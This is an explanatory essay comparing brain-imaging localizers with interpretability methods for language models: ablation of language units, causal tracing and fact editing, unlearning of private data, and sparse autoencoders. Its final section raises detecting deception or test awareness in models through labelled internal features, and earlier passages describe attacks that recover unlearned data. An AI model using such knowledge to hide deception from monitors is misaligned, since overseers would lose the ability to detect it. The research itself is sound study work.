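Suppose the population average at some point is 0.2 and a short scan of one person gives 0.8. If the variance between people is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.12, the weight w on the person's own scan is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.35. A scan ten times as long would reduce the noise variance to 0.012 and raise the estimate to 0.66. If people hardly differed at that point, with a variance of 0.0025, the short scan would raise the estimate only to 0.21. The method therefore gives more weight to an unusual measurement where people are known to vary more.

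Derman's team built its priors from 348 people in the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of scans from healthy young adults. They started with 1,206 people and excluded those who moved too much or had too little usable data, then kept only one member of each family and balanced the sexes within each age group. They advise against using these priors for children, elderly people or patients with neurological conditions. A stroke may move a function to a place where healthy people almost never have it, and the true location would then be dismissed as noise, as in the example with an estimate of 0.21.

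Individual maps can also prevent errors in measuring how strongly two regions are connected, which researchers usually judge from how closely their signals correlate. Suppose the signals of two regions correlate perfectly in everyone, but in one person, half of the first region's template outline covers unrelated tissue with equally strong fluctuations. The measured correlation would fall from 1.0 to 0.71, and a researcher would report a weaker connection in this person even though only the region's location is unusual.

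Correlations in resting-state fMRI show which voxels belong together but not what they do. To label a network found this way, researchers have to match it to an existing map or test it with a task such as reading sentences.

### When a group map is the better tool

Group maps are better for finding regions that nobody has thought to look for. A localizer with five left-hemisphere parcels can't reveal a language area anywhere else. *The Extended Language Network* searched the whole brain and found 17 areas beyond the core language regions and their right-hemisphere counterparts. Seven were in the cortex and ten were below it, five of them in the cerebellum. Fedorenko's 2010 method itself depended on group data, since the team drew its parcels from the combined maps of 25 people. EvLab's *What are the advantages of functional localizers over traditional group-averaging methods?*, which argues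 for localizers, treats group analysis as a useful complement.

Some questions are about location itself, such as what an injury at a given place will do. To predict that, a doctor needs to know what function the place usually has in other people. If a patient has lost a function, a localizer may find no response, and Saxe and colleagues conceded that coordinates or anatomical landmarks may then be the only way to define regions in advance. They also saw no need for a localizer in structures such as the amygdala and hippocampus, which researchers can identify on each person's anatomical scan.

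*Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (2026), a study of recovery after stroke, used both individual language regions and a voxel-by-voxel analysis of the whole group. The individual method accounted for activity that damage might have displaced, and it required fewer statistical tests. The group analysis could detect activity outside the four large areas covered by the individual method.

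## A brain-imaging localizer applied to language models

Fedorenko's localizer finds the language areas of a single brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave the same material to large language models. They called the units that responded most to sentences the model's language network, then switched them off to see what the model could no longer do. Since the preprint appeared in November 2024, other teams have extended or questioned the method.

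### Choosing the units

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. For each token, a block receives a long list of numbers, adds its own results to them and hands the list on. AlKhamissi's team counted every number in a block's output as a unit. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 blocks with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units. The localizer then had four steps:

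1. The team took 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords from the brain-imaging material. They cut each to 12 tokens, because models break nonwords into more pieces than ordinary words.
2. They ran each item through the model and recorded every unit's value at the last token.
3. They gave each unit a score for how much more strongly it responded to sentences, ignoring whether its values were positive or negative.
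4. They kept the highest-scoring units, from 0.125% to 1% of the total.

The score is the t-value from Welch's t-test:

t = (S − N) / √(V<sub>S</sub>/240 + V<sub>N</sub>/240)

S and N are the unit's average responses to sentences and nonwords, and V<sub>S</sub> and V<sub>N</sub> are the variances of those responses. A unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 1.0 for nonwords, with a variance of 0.25 for each, scores 4.4. One that averages 5 and 3, with a variance of 100 for each, scores 2.2, so a unit with a smaller difference can rank higher if its responses vary less. Yarkoni's objection that z-scores depend on the amount of data does not apply here, because every unit responds to the same 480 items.

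The team located language units in 18 models and ablated them, by setting them to zero, in ten of those models. None of the ten had more than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For comparison, the team also ablated equal numbers of units picked at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results over three random draws.

### Losses on language tests

Two of the three benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, test grammar. The third, GLUE, covers broader tasks, such as judging whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks and ten models, calculated from the published results.

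| Share of units switched off | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

On BLiMP, where a model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair and guessing scores 50%, removing the 1% of units that the localizer selected lowered the average score from 82.7% to 58.7%. Four of the ten models ended within four points of 50%. The damage was also obvious in ordinary output. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B finished the phrase correctly both when intact and after losing a random 1% of its units, but without its language units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

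All ten models lost more points when the team switched off language units than when it switched off random ones, but the size of the loss varied widely. Gemma-2B lost 24 points with 46 language units switched off, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost less than two with 163 switched off. AlKhamissi told EPFL, the Swiss university where the project was based, that there were probably fewer than 100 crucial units, or about 1%. But 1% of the units in these ten models is between 368 and 2,048.

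### Hard sums and false beliefs

The team then borrowed two more localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard sums with easy ones to find the brain's multiple demand network, the regions that respond to mental effort of any kind. The other compares stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories in which a photograph, map or text is out of date, to find regions involved in reasoning about other minds. The models received 100 sums of each kind but only ten stories of each kind.

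The team tested the first set of units with multiple-choice mathematics questions that had four options. They tested the second with short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or absent. The models had to choose between two answers about where a character would look or where the object was.

| Model and test | Intact | Localized 1% off | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|
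| Ten models, mathematics | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Ten models, false beliefs | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false beliefs | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, false beliefs | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues reported specialized units for mathematics in three models and for reasoning about other minds in four. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units reduced accuracy on false-belief questions far more than ablating the supposedly relevant units. Some models also scored so low before ablation that their accuracy could not fall much further. Llama-3.2-3B, which is not in the table, answered only 10% of the false-belief questions correctly when intact.

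Even the positive results are hard to interpret. The team expected damage to a multiple demand network to reduce accuracy most on the hardest questions, and reported this pattern in Phi-3.5-Mini. But that model's accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than five on the hardest. Accuracy on the hardest questions had less room to fall, since the intact model scored 32% on them and guessing would give 25%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the units handle difficulty.

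A larger follow-up weakened the case further. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They compared the effect of removing the top 1% of units with that of removing the least active 1% and with 15 random draws. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both alternatives on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing units chosen by the sums localizer also hurt performance on all three tests of reasoning about minds more than removing units chosen by the false-belief localizer did. The study did not repeat the language experiment, so it counts against the two newer localizers but not directly against the original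 one.

### What exact recording solves

Several difficulties with fMRI don't arise in language models. Blood flow and voxels don't blur the measurement, and researchers locate units separately in each model, so they don't have to warp one model onto another. They can also test whether the units are necessary by switching them off.

Even when a unit is measured exactly, its role may not be simple, because it can take part in several computations or share a single computation with many other units. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* that choosing individual units may miss such distributed structure.

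Researchers can also reintroduce averaging when they summarize their results. Kryvosheieva's team applied the localizer method to grammar in seven models and found an average loss of 7.61 percentage points after ablation, with losses in individual models ranging from 0.76 to 20.91 points. The average describes neither extreme well, much as a group map can poorly describe an individual brain.

### What the contrast selects

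Sentences differ from nonwords in meaning and grammar, but also in how common their tokens are and how easily a model can predict the next one. A unit that tracks any of these differences could receive a high score. The label "language unit" is therefore a hypothesis about which difference produced the score, as "semantic processing" was for the word task in the scanner.

Other contrasts can narrow the possibilities. AlKhamissi's team recorded the chosen units' responses to new sentences, scrambled words, grammatical sentences with invented words, and scrambled nonwords. The pattern resembled that of human language areas, which respond most to sentences and least to scrambled nonwords. The units also responded less to equations, computer code and random characters than to sentences. Code is often predictable, so the units' weak response to it suggests that predictability isn't the whole explanation.

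The team also found that language units predicted people's brain responses to sentences better than random units did, but only in small sets. With 0.5% or 1% of a model's units, the advantage was no longer significant in either of two brain datasets. Yet disabling the 1% sets caused the greatest average loss of language ability, so a set of units can be important to a model's language ability without predicting brain responses significantly better than random units do.

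Even a narrower contrast can leave a unit's function unclear. Kryvosheieva's study compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 grammatical phenomena. Units for different kinds of agreement, such as "the keys are" and "these keys", overlapped by 15 to 23%, which the team took as evidence of a shared resource for agreement. As a control, they replaced a noun or verb with a word that changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, while units for other grammatical phenomena overlapped with them by only 6 to 8%. Some "agreement" units may therefore respond to any word that seems out of place.

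Results also depend on how researchers rank units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but only five showed a clear effect in both directions. Changing the measure of importance changed which language stood out and how clearly, but the finding that most models have some language-specific structure held.

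### A fixed percentage always finds something

Selecting the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's units yields 1,310 units even if none has a real preference. This is a particular concern for the false-belief localizer, which ranked tens of thousands of units using only 20 stories. The units it selected were scattered more widely across the blocks than the language units, and AlKhamissi's team suspected that the small number of stories might be the reason.

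Choosing units twice, from separate stimuli, directly tests whether a localizer finds stable preferences. If the rankings were pure noise, two selections of 1% of the units would share about 1% of their members. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for each grammatical phenomenon in half and found overlaps of 63 to 95%, so the preferences were stable. When they randomly labeled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%.

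However, a stable preference need not matter to performance. The phenomena with the most consistent units did not reliably show the largest drops in accuracy after ablation. To test whether the units were necessary, the team selected them using half of the sentences and tested the ablated model on the other half. Removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Removing 5% lowered it by 15.17 and 12.72 points respectively, which narrowed the gap from 5.93 points to 2.45.

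A stable set of units also need not be a single system. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) traced the parts of models that support five tasks involving linguistic form and did not find especially high overlap among them, although these parts could do one another's tasks better than other kinds of task. A test that compares sentences with nonwords can select many such parts as one set without showing that they work together.

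### Random units as a comparison

AlKhamissi's team matched the random units to the language units only in number. The language units were concentrated in certain blocks, so removing them could disable a much larger share of the units in those blocks than removing random units would. Setting a unit to zero also changes it more if its usual value is far from zero. A better comparison would use units from the same blocks and change their values by the same amount.

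*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used such a control for neurons tied to particular languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters shifted each neuron's value towards its average for other languages, then shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same amount relative to each neuron's normal variation. Shifting the random neurons did about 1% as much damage and harmed the target language no more than the others. This is strong evidence that the layer and size of a change need not explain its effect. However, these neurons were selected by a different method, so the units found by comparing sentences with nonwords still need the same test.

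The value used to replace the units can change the comparison considerably. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units' values with the average over the whole model instead of zero, scores fell by 7.88 points for the top units and 5.82 for random ones. In five of the seven models that average was almost zero, so the two procedures were nearly identical. Most of the extra damage from replacing random units with the average rather than zero therefore probably came from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, and provides little evidence about the localizer in general.

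In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged model's errors with those of 278 people who had language difficulties after a stroke. Adding noise to units chosen by a localizer reproduced the patients' mixtures of errors no better than adding noise without using a localizer. The localizer used the naming task rather than sentences and nonwords, but the result still shows that humanlike errors after damage are not evidence that the damage hit a specialized language network.

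### Damage outside language

People with severe damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no such separation in models. A model without its language units cannot process a written question, so it will fail any task put to it in words. Poor scores on language tests could therefore reflect a general breakdown. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case in which zeroing 1% of the parameters in a "core" language region made a model's predictions worse by several orders of magnitude. To show that damage is specific to language, researchers need to find an unrelated ability that survives it.

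Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, provide the best evidence so far that this can happen. The team, which included Fedorenko, used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. "The keys on the table" should lead to "are", for example, and "The key on the table" to "is". The team scored each neuron inside the blocks as follows:

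score = (value for the original − value for the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's value would affect the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron scores highly only if it both distinguishes the two questions and influences the answer. This addresses a weakness of the original localizer, which selects units by their response alone.

Han's team selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. They replaced each selected neuron's normal value with the value it would have had for the alternative question.

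| Source of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Each row's neurons are a better comparison for the other rows than random neurons would be, because the team chose all the neurons the same way. The difference was significant in every domain except social reasoning.

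The inserted values could exaggerate the separation. Suppose a neuron helps the model read the word "plus" in a sum. If both versions of the sum contain "plus", the neuron's value will hardly change, and replacing it will do no harm even if the neuron is essential. Setting the neurons to zero avoids this problem. When the team zeroed the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, performance fell by 8.5% on other language tasks and 0.7% on tasks in other domains. The effect was less than half as large as with inserted values, but still specific.

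Tasks in the same domain also shared vocabulary and sometimes a question format. Grouping the tasks by similarity of wording recovered the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. The team also applied the procedure to GPT-2, a small early model that fails the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although it may contribute.

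These findings do not show that a model can lose language and keep reasoning. Most of the language tasks tested grammatical details such as agreement, and the damaged models could still read the questions. AlKhamissi's ablations were far more destructive, perhaps because they removed numbers from the blocks' outputs, which later blocks use for every kind of task. Han and colleagues worked on neurons inside the blocks and removed a much smaller share.

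Han's team found specialized reasoning neurons, but Jamaa and colleagues did not. Model size does not explain the difference, since four of the same models appear in both studies. The teams differed in how they chose units, where in the model they looked and which tasks they used, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. The separation between domains in Han's results also weakens as the share of selected neurons grows. In Qwen2.5-32B, damage within a domain was about 13 times the damage outside it when the team removed 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times when it removed 5%. The most influential neurons are specialized, but no clear cutoff, at 1% or any other percentage, separates them from the larger population that contributes to many tasks.

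## Locating and editing facts in language models

Ablation shows what a model can no longer do without certain units, but it is an imprecise way to look for a single fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) instead damaged the input, then restored the model's internal activity at one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. They called this causal tracing and used it to decide where to rewrite a fact. The rewriting worked so well that it seemed to confirm the location. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that rewriting also worked in places where tracing had detected little.

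### Restoring one state at a time

Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list of numbers, its state. Causal tracing compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record every token's state at every layer.
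2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model largely loses track of the subject.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean state at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect of a place is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For this prompt in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, Hase and colleagues report that the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one place raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect there would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability that the noise removed.

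Meng's team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect in the middle layers was new. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model computes its answer from them.

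Most of the recovery came from the MLPs. Restoring only their contributions at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the MLPs above those layers must do some necessary processing of the subject's name. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

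Tracing also has limited resolution. To study MLPs, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten, and the effects grow with the number restored. This blurs the map across layers, similar to how smoothing blurs a brain image.

### Rewriting the Space Needle's location

Meng's team then treated part of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, which stands for the subject, into a value, which stands for its properties. Let W be the MLP's second matrix of weights, k the key for "Space Needle" and v a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

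W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other memories.

In one test, the team edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", the edited model generated text saying he invented the first vaccine, although nobody had trained it on that sentence. The model placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy both before and after the edit.

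Across 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on nearly all edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where nothing should have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When the edits were made by ordinary retraining of one layer instead, that figure fell to 40.4%.

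ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also large. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts and how. But they conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit is little evidence of which layer stored the fact before.

### Checking the match fact by fact

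Meng's team had found that layers with large average tracing effects were, on average, good layers to edit. Averages can hide differences between individual cases, as the group maps of Broca's area did, so Hase's team compared tracing effects with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J got right. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

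For each fact, they used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, were slightly harder to change there (correlation −0.13), though they should have been easier to change if tracing identified good places to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

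The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, and the near-perfect scores elsewhere left little for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts had more room to vary, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variation explained by the layer.

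Inserting a falsehood may have been too different from tracing for their results to match. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, each with four editing methods. The table uses their example prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and its ranges cover the four methods.

| Editing problem | Goal | Variation explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
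|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer from the corrupted run | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even with a noisy subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the task most like it, since both start from a noisy subject and aim at the right answer. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, where location might be expected to matter most. The results were much the same for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so they can't be explained simply by every layer holding a bit of every fact.

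### Carrying information and overriding it

Tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to bring back an answer, while editing works wherever a change is strong enough to override that answer. These places can differ because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose layers 5, 10 and 15 add 1, 4 and 1 units of support for "Seattle". Restoring layer 10 recovers most of the support, so tracing identifies that layer. But an edit that adds 10 units of support for "Paris" will override "Seattle" at any of the three layers. The edit may fail at the model's last layer, where no later attention can carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt.

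Hase and colleagues summed up this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they found it odd that a fact can enter at so many points, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily rearranging a model's layers does great damage.

The gap resembles the one between a brain region being active, selective and necessary for a function. Tracing is stronger evidence than an activation map because researchers intervene and observe the result. But it does not show that a layer is selective, since the same layer may carry thousands of other facts, or that it is necessary, since other layers may carry the same information. Hase's team also came closer to testing necessity by setting MLP outputs for the subject to zero and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. The results did not predict where edits would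 work either.

Editing a fact in a language model is like applying current to the cortex during surgery, which can stop a patient from naming a picture without showing that the tissue stores the name. The comparison with the brain is limited, because causal tracing copies activity from a normal run of a model into one spot of a disrupted run, and nobody can do this in a brain. fMRI has no equivalent, and researchers have much weaker tools for testing whether a region's activity is sufficient for a memory.

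### Tracing as a description of normal recall

Hase and colleagues hold that tracing can correctly describe where a model carries information while it recalls a fact, even if it is no guide to editing. Tracing was also useful in drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this view in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Three measures of recall (tracing, a gradient-based measure, and switching off MLPs) identified the same tokens and layers. In the model LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the model Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. The three measures still agreed in Dream, so poor measurement of recall is unlikely to explain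 the low correlation.

However, the layer where tracing results peak can vary with the prompt's wording and the model's training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". The last prompt could also lead to "France" or "the world", so it may not test the same fact, but two near-identical sentences about the Space Needle also differed by four layers. According to *Moir* (2026), the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, although the general shape of the results stayed the same. Tracing can therefore support a claim about a broad range of layers, but it gives little support to a claim that one layer holds a fact.

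### Choosing where to edit since 2025

Many editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, traced the formulas and descriptions of rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, and instances of the same rules to layers 13 to 15. It then edited the two ranges separately.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether each fact needs to be edited at its own layer. The team edited facts from five datasets at every layer of three models, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer overall. The single layer was nearly as good in most cases, usually with a success rate above 95%. The comparison even favoured the fact-specific layers, because the team chose them using the same score it then reported.

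The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, where layers chosen by tracing did worse still:

| Model, biographies | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 83% | 69% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93% | 85% | 68% |

A layer that worked well on one dataset usually worked well on others, but the best layer differed between models. This fits Hase's result. The best layer to edit seems to depend mainly on how the model is built and trained, and much less on where it carries a particular fact.

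Some positive results are modest. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing traced layers with editing the last three layers of Gemma3. Editing the traced layers scored higher on a fine-grained measure of generalization (75.0 versus 70.9) but lower on a fine-grained measure of whether other knowledge survived (17.4 versus 19.8). Most other scores hardly differed. The last layers are also a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did at the last layer of GPT-J. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at layers and words with larger tracing effects. Like Meng's original study, this result relates averages, so it does not show that tracing can pick the right layer for an individual fact.

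Locating facts at a finer scale may help more. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons instead of whole layers and reported better edits than methods based on causal tracing, both in changing the target fact and in leaving other facts unchanged.

Successful edits are also weak evidence that a location is correct. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined attempts to change a model's behaviour by altering the activity of selected attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer. Altering randomly chosen heads worked about as well, which an experiment that edited only the selected heads would not have shown.

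### Removing a fact for good

Developers may want to remove private or dangerous information from a model entirely, which researchers call unlearning. Where the information is stored could matter more for unlearning than for editing, because information that a model merely stops expressing may come back.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested three methods for locating facts about invented authors in language models. They restricted unlearning to the 10% of MLP value vectors (the lists of numbers an MLP adds to a token's state) that each method ranked highest. Picking 10% at random gave a better balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest. In OLMo2-7B, for example, random selection scored 0.582 on their measure of this balance, while the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

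The methods might have found the wrong place, so the team controlled where the facts were stored. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, then taught it the facts to be unlearned while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change. Judged by the model's answers, unlearning confined to those same vectors did not work measurably better than unlearning confined to a different 10%. This held for two models and four unlearning methods, with no p-value below 0.3.

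In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They planted the personal details of invented people in randomly chosen weights of two models, then ran existing unlearning methods. To measure precision, they estimated how often a weight that held the information showed more sign of being targeted than one that did not, where chance is 50%. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method reached only 51.5%, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the true locations reached 91.5%.

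The team then trained the models on other personal data and asked for the deleted addresses again, up to 200 times. The method with the true locations leaked the fewest addresses, but for numerical details, the best existing method resisted the attack equally well.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee's team applied the same unlearning method to the right and wrong weights, but did not try to recover the facts afterward. Boglioni's team did try, but its main comparison was between the informed method and different algorithms, so part of the advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the choice of weights. To separate the two explanations, researchers could apply one method to the right weights and, separately, to random ones, then run the recovery attack in both cases.

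Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, had already made a similar comparison using facts that models learned in ordinary training. They changed which sports the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, using the same training procedure and about the same number of weights for each set of locations. They chose one set using causal tracing and similar methods. Another came from the layers where a linear probe's accuracy in identifying an athlete's sport rose sharply, which the team took to be where the model looks up the sport.

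Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions than edits at traced locations. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited at traced locations recovered up to 63% of the supposedly lost facts about the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. They think tracing tends to pick out components that turn stored knowledge into an answer of a particular form, so changing those components leaves the knowledge available by other routes.

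This is the best evidence so far that finding the right place to edit helps, although the retraining test was informative for only one of the team's tasks. In the others, the facts were too easy or too hard to recover wherever the edit was made. The team also found that linear probes could still decode the original sport from early layers after edits at traced locations. This is weaker evidence because probes had been used to help choose the lookup layers.

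*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference for whole concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

Removal can also harm knowledge that the model should keep, and location is only part of that problem. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores a piece of knowledge from how much structure that knowledge shares with other knowledge. Two facts may occupy a well-defined place and still be hard to separate. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in compact places, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine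 it to chosen weights from the start.

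## Reading a model's state from labelled features

Asking a model where the Space Needle is will show whether it knows, but asking is much less useful for finding out whether the model is deceiving its user or has recognized a conversation as a test. Some researchers therefore look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deception, label it "deception", and treat its later appearance as a sign of deception. This is a reverse inference, like the newspaper columnists' step from an active insula to disgust. It is much easier to test in a model than in a brain, because researchers can run a model on millions of texts. These tests have often shown that a label was too simple.

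### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

A single unit in a language model may respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as legal citations, Korean verbs and recipes. A widely held explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have units. They can do this by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of values across many units.

Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three concepts. It could use these directions:

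| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same value for weather and cookery, so nobody could label it by looking at it alone. A later layer can still detect deceit by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in the "deceit" row and adding the results. The total is 1 for deceit and −0.5 for weather or cookery, and the layer can discard negative totals. The scheme fails if all three concepts occur together, because their values add up to zero, but this is rare because most texts involve only a tiny share of the concepts a model represents.

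A voxel mixes signals from many cells because the scanner's resolution is limited, and smaller voxels may separate them. But superposition is a property of the network itself, so it remains even when every unit is recorded exactly.

### Rewriting activity as features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers at one point in the model, x, and rewrites it as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

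x ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. In a common version, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

squared error of the sum + λ × (f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub> + …)

The activities are never negative, so the second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A list of 4,096 numbers might have a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 50 of which are active for any one token.

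The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and training favours directions that recur often and account for much of the activity. A concept may get no feature if it is so rare in the training text that a feature for it would hardly reduce the reconstruction error. The absence of an active "deception" feature is therefore no evidence of honesty, because the dictionary may have no feature for the kind of deception in question.

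### How a feature gets its label

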